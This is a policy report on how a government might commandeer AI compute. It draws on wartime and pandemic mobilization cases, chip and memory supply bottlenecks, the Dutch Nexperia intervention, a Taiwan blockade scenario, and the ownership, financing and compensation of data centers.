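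Even the Manhattan Project suffered from the inflation of priority ratings. Its ordinary rating in 1942 was AA-3, which was too low to compete for scarce materials. General Leslie Groves, who took command in September, went to Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, and threatened to take the matter to the president. Nelson let him use AAA, the highest rating, and Groves agreed to keep using AA-3 where he could. That restraint helped keep AAA rare enough to work. Copper was so scarce that the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for electrical conductors in its uranium plant.

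The Army tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, three years after it took over the project, and had two working designs by then. Martin and Halina argue that this speed depended on unusual conditions. Physicists had already worked out the basic science, the goal was precise, and many of the world's experts had fled to the United States and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In 2019, Martin and Halina also doubted that anyone would concentrate so much money on AI, but private investment has since proved them wrong. Their point about the goal holds up better, because a test shows whether a bomb works, while officials in charge of an AI project might disagree for years about whether it had succeeded.

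The project's control did not end with the war. In January 1947 its plants passed to a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Korean War allocations

In 1951 the government used the DPA to revive the wartime system for allocating steel, copper and aluminum. It could limit civilian uses of these metals fairly quickly. It also offered loans, purchase guarantees and tax breaks to private companies that built new plants.

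The new plants took years to build. Aluminum production rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million by 1954, as Schadlow (2025) reports in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. Nitrogen capacity rose from 1.6 million tons in 1950 to 2.9 million in 1955. The fighting in Korea ended in July 1953, so some of the expansion came too late for the war that prompted it. Congress had also ended most civilian controls by then.

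In later decades, a priority rating could still work when few programs had one. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave a DX rating to armored vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. The rating put the vehicles first in line for steel and other critical components.

### Ventilators and vaccines

In the spring of 2020 the government used the DPA to order ventilators from General Motors. The contract was worth $489.4 million for 30,000 machines (Levin 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*), or about $16,300 each. GM delivered the first ventilators within weeks and the last around the end of August. But GM was already working with Ventec, a small company with a proven design, before the president issued his order, so compulsion may have added little. By the end of the summer doctors were using ventilators less, and many of the machines went into storage. The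 government's control ended when GM completed the contract.

Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, relied mainly on money. The health and defense departments paid for vaccine trials and factory expansion, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The companies kept their plants and patents. Regulators authorized the first vaccine seven months later, in December. Its maker, Pfizer, had taken a large advance order but no federal money for development. Researchers had spent years developing the underlying technology before the pandemic.

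The government did use compulsion for supplies by putting priority ratings on vaccine contracts, and this delayed treatment for other patients. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics ran short of a drug for thyroid eye disease because vaccine orders had taken its production slots at Catalent, a contract manufacturer. Some patients had to wait months.

### Lags and costs

| Case | From order to output | Government money | What went short or wrong |
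|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–20 | Weeks to months for rerouting, about 6 months for new locomotives | About $1.7 billion in losses and guarantees | Maintenance, according to the owners |
| Controlled Materials Plan | 8 months from announcement to full force | Mostly administration | Metal for civilian goods |
| Willow Run | About 18 months to the first bomber, 3 years to full output | Construction of the plant | Housing and labor |
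| Alcoa's wartime expansion | About 2 years to triple output | Construction of plants | Materials for factories in general |
| Montgomery Ward | No extra output | Small | Public support |
| Manhattan Project | 3 years | $2 billion | Scarce materials and scientists |
| Korean War aluminum | 4 years to double output | Loans, guarantees and tax breaks | Metal for civilian goods |
| Ventilators | Weeks to the first, about 5 months to all 30,000 | $489 million | Many machines came too late |
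| Operation Warp Speed | 7 months to the first authorized vaccine | Roughly $18 billion by late 2020 | Production slots for other drugs |

Mobilization was fast when it redirected something that already existed, such as railroad track or a tested ventilator design. New capacity usually took years, even when the government paid for almost everything. Operation Warp Speed is a partial exception because vaccine makers could adapt existing plants and build on existing research. If compute follows the same pattern, a government could get time on a running cluster within weeks but would wait years for a new fab.

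Officials nearly always kept private managers, presumably because few officials could run a railroad or a bomber plant. Even when the government replaced the managers of Brewster Aeronautical, it chose new private ones, and Sewell Avery kept managing Montgomery Ward from outside the building. A commandeered data center would therefore probably keep its engineers. Although someone else would set their deadlines, many of their safety habits might survive the takeover at first.

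Most seizures were attempts to settle a dispute. Ending a strike restores lost production but does not raise a plant's capacity, and the Brewster seizure is weak evidence that a seizure can do more. A government that seized a data center to end a dispute with its owner might restore the previous output, but getting more from the same chips would require technical improvements that a change of control does not supply.

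Government control usually ended within two years of the emergency. The Manhattan Project was different because its plants and bombs had no private owners to return them to. A commandeered data center would have an owner, but a model the government trained there might not, so officials could return the data center and keep the model, its most important product.

### Doubts about the production miracle

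Popular accounts of the Second World War often credit central planning. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that the Controlled Materials Plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Annual figures support his claim, since munitions output rose from about $32 billion in 1942 to $56 billion in 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff found in the monthly figures that munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Copper production had peaked the month before. In the following quarter the agencies passed on only 93 percent of their carbon steel allotments to contractors, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to the California gold rush, because the government offered good prices and companies and workers rushed in. Corporate profits after taxes rose about 40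 percent between 1939 and 1942.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt one possible defense of the plan, that companies started adjusting when it was announced in November 1942, because a manufacturer that expects rationing has a reason to hoard. They find weak signs of a positive effect, but their estimates are too imprecise to show its size. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, labor productivity rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its next peak, so the plan can have raised it by at most that much, and probably by much less.

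The timing test covers only this one plan, though. By mid-1943 the government had already banned civilian car production, paid for factories and cut programs that industry could not complete. The Army's supply program for 1942, for example, had fallen from $62 billion to $31 billion, about what industry delivered. The gold rush also depended on a government willing to buy nearly everything. The evidence against detailed rationing as the cause of the boom is therefore much stronger than the evidence against government direction in general.

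Alexander Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, or nearly a fifth in total. Total factor productivity is the amount produced from a given amount of labor and capital. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, he attributes the decline mainly to factories suddenly having to make unfamiliar products. Most of what they learned applied only to those products, so it was of little use after the war. Rockoff, introducing a symposium on Field's book, calls the argument persuasive.

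The usual answer is that output can rise even when productivity falls. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) notes that total manufacturing output still rose substantially, and a government at war may accept waste if it gets more tanks. Munitions plants also improved with practice. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries were in 1939, but output per worker in munitions was rising fast by then.

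A state AI project could suffer a similar loss of efficiency if it moved teams onto unfamiliar hardware or software. What the teams learned might last longer than what workers learned in bomber plants, because methods from one training run often help with the next.

### Famous successes and idle factories

The famous mobilizations are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. In 1917 Congress voted $640 million for an air fleet, and the Army planned more than 20,000 planes. By the armistice, only about 1,200 American-built combat planes had reached France, and American pilots mostly flew French ones. In 1980 Congress started a large program to make synthetic fuel from coal and oil shale, partly through the Defense Production Act. Oil prices then fell, and Congress shut down the main agency a few years later, with production far short of its goals.

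The Second World War was also a total war that began after a depression. Most Americans agreed on the goal once Japan had attacked, and the country had millions of unemployed workers to put into factories. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that munitions output grew faster when more people were out of work. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American war effort, warns that nostalgia for it will not make future mobilizations more effective. Duncan makes a similar objection to Wilson, who draws lessons from the war for climate change and health care. Duncan argues that the war economy had one goal, while a peacetime economy has many conflicting ones.

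A government that wanted compute in 2026 would find far less idle capacity. Paying customers already use most of the best chips, so a state project could grow quickly only by taking compute from them. The alternative is to build more, but the Willow Run bomber plant was slow to reach full production even with government money and an experienced manufacturer.

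## Chip fabrication under state control

A government that wants more AI chips can claim a larger share of what existing factories make, convert factories that make other chips, or build new factories. All three options depend on foreign companies, because no country makes advanced AI chips on its own.

### From design to finished board

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the AI chips outside China. Their engineers use specialized software, much of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, to produce a detailed plan of a chip's transistors and wiring.

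A fab copies this plan onto silicon wafers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, and etch away or add material along the pattern. The finest layers need ASML machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. After months of processing, a wafer holds several dozen large AI dies (unpackaged chips).

Taiwan's TSMC dominates contract chipmaking, with a record 72.5 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts South Korea's Samsung at 5.9 percent and China's SMIC at 5.4 percent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the advanced processes that AI chips need.

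The die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that can feed it data fast enough. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. But Micron makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers.

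### Redirecting, converting and building

A priority order works fastest on chips that are nearly finished. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. A government could get finished chips within days, but it would wait about two months for dies entering packaging and four months or more for wafers at the start of the line. The order wouldn't increase production, so every chip the government received would be taken from another customer.

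The difficulty of converting a fab to AI chips depends on how closely its current process matches the one the chips were designed for. A line that makes phone processors can switch to AI chips of the same process generation once it has the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. TSMC has also moved some capacity from one generation to the next, because the two share most of their tools. Moving a design to another company's process is much harder, because engineers have to redo much of the design and test it again, which can take more than a year. An old fab that makes chips for washing machines would need almost all new tools, so a conversion could reuse little beyond the building. Car plants converted in 1942 were similarly slower to produce bombers than trucks.

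TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the best recent evidence of how long it takes to build a fab. The company announced the project in 2020, and the first fab reached volume production in late 2024. TSMC usually needs about two years to build and equip a fab in Asia, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*, but labor shortages delayed the Arizona fab.

A fab still needs a lot of work after its building is finished. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the second fab's structure was completed in 2025, but TSMC plans to start volume production there in the second half of 2027. Before then, the company has to install the tools, make the line produce good chips consistently, and let customers test their designs on it. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, put the start of tool installation in the last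 quarter of 2026. The third fab, which broke ground in April 2025, should get its first tools in September 2027 and reach volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on December 4, 2026, without naming a production date.

Money and urgency speed up fab construction a little. In late 2024 the US government's NIST listed the second fab for 2028, and TSMC has since brought the date forward by a few quarters to meet demand. But the work still takes years, even though TSMC is the most experienced chipmaker in the world, has committed $265 billion to the site and wants it finished. A state that took over the project would be unlikely to build faster.

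| Goal | Approximate time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim finished chips | Days to weeks | Other customers lose theirs |
| Claim wafers at the start of the line | 4 months or more | Memory and packaging |
| Switch a line to AI chips of the same generation | 4 months plus new masks and tests | Memory and packaging |
| Move a chip design to another company's process | A year or more | Design engineers |
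| Build a packaging line | Perhaps 1 to 2 years | Tools and materials |
| Build an advanced fab | 3 to 5 years | Construction, tools and skilled staff |

Packaging is the most promising place to build capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 by the end of 2025. It may reach 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce figures cited in techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. Capacity would then have nearly doubled twice in two years, but TSMC already had the expertise to expand it.

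### What a seized fab still needs

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and needs constant maintenance, much of it by ASML's own technicians. If ASML stopped sending technicians and spare parts, the machines would fail one after another. ASML might also be able to shut them down immediately, since it reportedly told Dutch officials in 2024 that it could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. Fabs also use tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so several governments could stop a fab by forbidding their companies to service it.

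A fab also uses up chemicals that few companies can make pure enough. Japan supplies most of the advanced photoresist. In 2019, during a political dispute, it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean companies kept their fabs running by drawing on stocks and finding other suppliers. This is only weak evidence that a seized fab could keep running under export controls, because Japan had slowed the exports with paperwork rather than stopping them.

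Chip designers are more vulnerable than fabs to losing access to software. In May 2025 the United States told the main suppliers of design software to stop selling to China, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. Chinese engineers could presumably keep using the copies they already had, but without updates a designer gradually loses the ability to design chips for new manufacturing processes.

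The hardest thing for a state to take is the knowledge of how to keep yield high. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 AI dies. At a yield of 80 percent, the fab gets 48 good ones. If the experienced engineers leave and yield drops to 40 percent, it gets 24, half as many from the same machines. Engineers keep yield high by noticing small drifts in thousands of settings, and much of what they know is not in any manual. TSMC sent many experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona and reached yields there comparable to those at home, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. So the knowledge can be transferred to a new site, at least when the company that holds it is willing.

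Dependence on foreign suppliers would also make it hard for China to seize Taiwan's fabs and keep them running. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

### The Dutch order against Nexperia

In 2025 a government took partial control of the chipmaker Nexperia, and the effects on output were visible within weeks. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes more than 110 billion simple, cheap chips a year for parts such as headlights and airbags. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia made its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that assembled and tested the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain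 in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

Dutch officials suspected Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech, of improperly moving assets, money and technology abroad. They were also worried because US officials had told them in June that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers reported in DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

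On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act on Nexperia. The order was milder than a seizure. It let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, and for up to a year the company needed approval to move parts of the business or dismiss executives. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) said, "The company's regular production process can continue." In a separate case brought by some of Nexperia's officials, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

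China blocked exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants on October 4, four days after the Dutch government's order. The Dutch government had some control over the head office and the company's European wafers, but none over the plant that turned most of those wafers into finished chips.

Carmakers soon ran short of chips that often cost only a few cents each. Bloomberg News' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025) reported that Honda halved output at its factory in Canada and shut its plant in Mexico on October 28. At the end of October, Volkswagen and Nissan each had enough parts for roughly another week, while Toyota saw little effect. According to DIGITIMES, in November Nissan cut output at a Japanese plant by 900 cars one week and planned to cut 1,400 the next, and about 2,500 of the 3,300 workers at a factory in Braga, Portugal, were on reduced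 hours or unpaid leave.

China eased the ban after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, at the end of October. On November 19, the Dutch minister suspended the order after 50 days. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's steps to restore supply as "a show of goodwill".

But the company had already split. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the company's Chinese units ignored head office, refused to pay for wafers, took the corporate seals that make documents binding in China, and told customers to pay into new bank accounts. Head office cut wafer deliveries to them, and Wingtech blamed the Dutch side for the entire dispute. Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* reported that in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation, kept Zhang suspended, and found that the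 split had severely disrupted production.

Each half of Nexperia then started to replace the other. The Chinese unit found Chinese wafer suppliers, began early production with them in July and August 2026, and expected to have a fully domestic supply chain for its three main product lines by year-end. The Dutch half expanded in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and the court there froze some of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia in turn sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

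On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million, and let the officials it had appointed look for new investors. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no force in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Two weeks later, Nexperia reported one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, mostly from losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries. Its revenue for the year barely changed, at $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue, by contrast, fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

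The case is a flawed test of state control. The order, the court's measures and a new American rule restricting subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies all arrived within about ten days, so China may have been responding to the United States as much as to the Netherlands. The court's measures also stayed in force after the minister withdrew the order, and they may explain the lasting split better than the order does. Finally, the Dutch government wanted to keep technology in Europe, which it may well have achieved, and never asked for more chips.

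The minister in the Nexperia case took no property and told the factories to keep operating, but still lost most of the company's finished output within a week. The company remained split after the order was lifted. AI chips would be harder to replace than Nexperia's, because carmakers could at least look for similar parts elsewhere.

### Who would lose from an allocation order

Wafer fabrication has limited the supply of AI chips less than packaging and memory have, though politicians talk about it most. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic output. Most of the remaining logic output went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Designers who needed more logic wafers could therefore outbid a phone company, but they had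 to wait for new capacity to get more memory or packaging.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM then became scarcer, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the shortage will last through 2027. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and big customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. Memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the four designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025. Newer chips also need more HBM. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its older H200.

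The effect of a state order would depend on which input limits production. For example, if the industry had enough logic dies each month for 900,000 AI chips, enough packaging for 600,000 and enough memory for 500,000, memory would limit output to 500,000 chips a month.

1. If a government doubles the supply of logic dies by taking wafers from phone makers, the industry still makes 500,000 AI chips, and there are fewer phones.
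2. If the government finds 10 percent more memory, the industry makes 550,000.
3. If the government finds no extra memory but claims 200,000 chips for its own project, everyone else gets 300,000 instead of 500,000, a cut of 40 percent.

The losses in the third case would fall unevenly. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so an order to them would take chips from their own models and their cloud customers. Nvidia sells to almost everyone and would have to choose which customers got fewer chips. Large buyers with long contracts would probably press for what remained, leaving startups, universities and foreign customers with the least. If a government wanted rival developers to keep checking each other's safety claims, it could unintentionally remove most of those developers this way.

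High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so a state order for memory companies to make more of it would take about three gigabytes from the supply for phones and PCs for every gigabyte of HBM it added.

An American order could not compel most of this extra production. The Defense Production Act covers Nvidia's sales and Micron's American plants, but not SK Hynix's fabs in Korea or TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan. Washington has more power to block foreign companies' sales than to claim their output. Its export controls ended most HBM sales to China after December 2024, including sales by Korean companies. Chinese customers expected the restriction, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month alone. Buyers who expected an allocation order would probably stockpile in the same way, which would worsen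 the shortage before the order took effect.

Logic chips may not remain easier to obtain than memory. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) already reported shortages of 3-nanometer capacity, packaging materials and production equipment in April. A state order written for the memory shortage could target the wrong component a year later.

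China's government can direct SMIC far more easily than the US government can direct TSMC, but SMIC has no EUV machines and Chinese memory companies are behind in HBM. Taking full control of SMIC would therefore give the state a bigger share of a small supply.

### If China blockaded Taiwan

A blockade of Taiwan would be the most likely reason for an American president to commandeer chip production, but it would also cut off most of the supply that could be commandeered.

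A blockade of Taiwan's ports alone might not stop chip exports at once, because chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air, and TSMC could keep exporting them while its supplies lasted. But Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its reserves of natural gas, which generates much of its electricity, would last roughly two weeks or less without rationing. Fabs need steady power, and even a short interruption can ruin wafers in process. The Taiwanese government would have to decide whether to give scarce electricity to fabs, hospitals or the army, and the American president would have no authority over that decision.

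Inside the United States, the president could start by commandeering finished chips in warehouses and servers still in assembly. He could also order TSMC's Arizona subsidiary to prioritize AI chips. Its working fab uses N4, a process in the same family as the one used for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, would be among the customers to lose out.

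Epoch AI's figures imply that the four American designers used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, or about 33,000 a month. If the Arizona fab can process 20,000 a month, an illustrative figure, it could supply about 60 percent of that. Chips from the 3-nanometer generation could not be made until the second fab is running.

The dies would then need packaging, and TSMC only began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. In a blockade, good American wafers could pile up unpackaged, much as Nexperia's European wafers were cut off from packaging in Dongguan. Intel, part-owned by the US government since 2025, does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and other companies have packaging lines elsewhere in Asia. They could take over some of the work, but engineers would have to adapt and retest chips designed for TSMC's method. Intel's fabs and Samsung's in Texas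 could also make AI chips, but redesigning the chips for a different process would take even longer.

Memory would have to come from South Korea, and a blockade of Taiwan might affect that supply. Korea's government would have its own claim on it if it feared a wider war. The fabs in Arizona would still depend on ASML's technicians, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese engineers whose families were living under the blockade. Some of these engineers might want to go home, and the Defense Production Act can't be used to make anyone stay in a job.

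TSMC expects its Arizona site, once complete, to have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips, according to TrendForce. That would make the American position much stronger in the 2030s. But if a blockade began in 2027, the United States would probably get few new AI chips for a year or more, and a president who wanted compute would have to rely on the chips already running in American data centers.

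## Data centers under state control

A few companies hold most of the chips already running in American data centers. But the company that owns a data center is often not the one that uses it, and other companies may hold its debt.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Analysts measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's compute.

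The location of the chips matters more to a government than the owner's nationality. Customs records summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. The estimates of use below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are very uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million.

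| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Main owners of the data centers | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google | Google's TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google | Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia, TPU |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX | Nvidia |

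These five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest serves smaller developers, openly available models, and the systems that choose ads and posts for Google and Meta. A government could therefore take a lot of compute without taking any from frontier developers, but it would still be taking it from the companies that own the data centers those developers use.

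The largest sites are easy to find because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. In November 2026 the largest was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Its servers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego's average demand, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis (946 megawatts) and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas (824 megawatts), came next.

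### Leases, lenders and guarantors

Lake Mariner, one of five sites that developers are building for Anthropic, shows how many parties a takeover could involve. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the contracts:

1. A project company set up by the developer TeraWulf owns the buildings and owes investors $3.2 billion.
2. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings for ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack.
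3. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss.
4. A separate company is buying the racks of TPU chips for Anthropic's sites with up to $34.5 billion of borrowed money. It leases them to Anthropic for five years.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom may owe the lenders as much as $29 billion.

If the government seized the site and Anthropic stopped paying for racks it could no longer use, Broadcom, Google and many insurers and funds could lose money, depending on how each contract treats a seizure. Lenders might then charge higher interest on the next data center. They already charge 8.5 percent on the part of the rack loan that Broadcom does not guarantee, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed part, although some of that gap exists because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

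A priority order would cause much less trouble. If the government rented the capacity at the market rate, the rent would still go to the lenders and nobody would default.

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it uses today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in the company's October 2026 share-offering documents, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, stresses a figure of $441 billion. A government that took over the company would have to decide whether to honor these contracts, and suppliers are building on the assumption that they will be honored.

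### Making seized clusters work together

Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips each need their own software. Engineers write the most performance-critical parts of a training program for one type of chip, and moving the program to another type can take months of rewriting and testing. The H100-equivalent doesn't reflect this work because it compares only chips' specified arithmetic speeds. Nvidia accounts for just over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a state project that used only Nvidia software would have to leave more than a third of the compute for other work.

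Anthropic is the best evidence that one organization can manage all three types of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, with Nvidia chips and TPUs making up the rest. But Anthropic developed that skill over years, and Amazon and Google helped because they wanted its business. DeepSeek's failed training runs on Huawei chips are a better guide to how a switch would go if officials ordered it.

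Distance between data centers can also slow training. When two sites train one model together, each works on different data, and they have to combine their adjustments to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, that means sending 2 terabytes each way, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second. If the calculation for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend more than half their time waiting.

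Engineers can reduce the waiting with faster links or less frequent exchanges. Google trained an early version of Gemini across several of its own data centers, which it had already connected with private fiber. A government that seized an Amazon campus in Indiana and a SpaceX campus in Tennessee would have to arrange such a link first. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets each site take hundreds of steps between exchanges. With 500 steps, the 16-second wait would come only once every 83 minutes. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

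Much AI work doesn't need one giant cluster. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and a state could start running separate experiments on scattered clusters almost immediately.

The staff are probably the most fragile part. A finished data center needs relatively few technicians, but large training runs break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Engineers have to find the faulty part quickly and restart from a saved copy, and they learn how to do that on their own company's systems. Officials could raise their pay or appeal to their patriotism, but these engineers could work elsewhere, and those who object most to the project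 would probably leave first. If they were also the people most worried about safety, the project would lose them just as it started to rush.

### What users would lose

AI companies use compute for research and training or for inference (running finished models). OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Across the industry, SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a projection that inference would take 65 percent of AI compute in 2026, and the investment firm Activant Capital puts the share at about two thirds, up from one third in 2023.

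Inference also serves free users. Companies do not publish the split between free and paid use, but if paying customers accounted for 60 percent of inference, they would use about 39 percent of all AI compute.

If a government took half of all compute for training, the loss to users would depend on which half it took:

| Share of compute that serves users | Research compute taken first | Both cut equally | Inference compute taken first |
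|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (OpenAI in 2025) | No loss | Half | Everything |
| 65 percent (industry projection for 2026) | 23 percent | Half | 77 percent |

Taking research compute first would stop the companies' work on new models, along with their safety research and much of their testing, which use the same pool. This table shows almost none of that disruption.

A provider that lost half its compute would not have to turn away half its users. Providers already ration compute by limiting usage and sending easy questions to smaller models, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains. If a small model needs a fifth of the compute of a large one, a provider that used only the large model could lose half its capacity and still answer every question by sending 37.5 percent of them to the large model and the rest to the small one. Someone asking about the weather wouldn't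 notice the change, but a software company whose coding agents need the best model would. Anthropic depends heavily on such customers, since about 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses and from developers who build on its models.

The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, losing half would take users back to the supply of about eight months earlier, but demand would not fall to match. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were already running into usage limits and outages in April 2026, even though no government had taken a share of the compute.

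### What the government would owe

A rough estimate of compensation can start from the cost of the hardware. If the government took half of the compute that the five developers used at the end of 2025, it would take about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. If one megawatt of server power supports about 945 of them, Epoch AI's figure for a typical mix of Nvidia chips, they would need about 3.2 gigawatts.

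A gigawatt of server capacity costs about $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). At that price, buying the 3.2 gigawatts outright would cost about $143 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives estimates per gigawatt of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, which would put the total between $113 billion and $194 billion. Used chips should be worth less. If the hardware lost a fifth of its original value each year, two-year-old sites would cost about $104 billion, though a shortage could keep prices up.

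Renting would be cheaper than buying for a short emergency. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large site costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, or about $28 billion for the seized half, assuming typical hardware lifespans. If the chips were worn out or obsolete after three years, the figure would be about $42 billion. But an owner is normally entitled to the market rent, which can be much higher than cost. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a little below typical one-year rates in 2024, the rent would be $54 billion a year. At that rate, buying would become cheaper after just over two and a half years.

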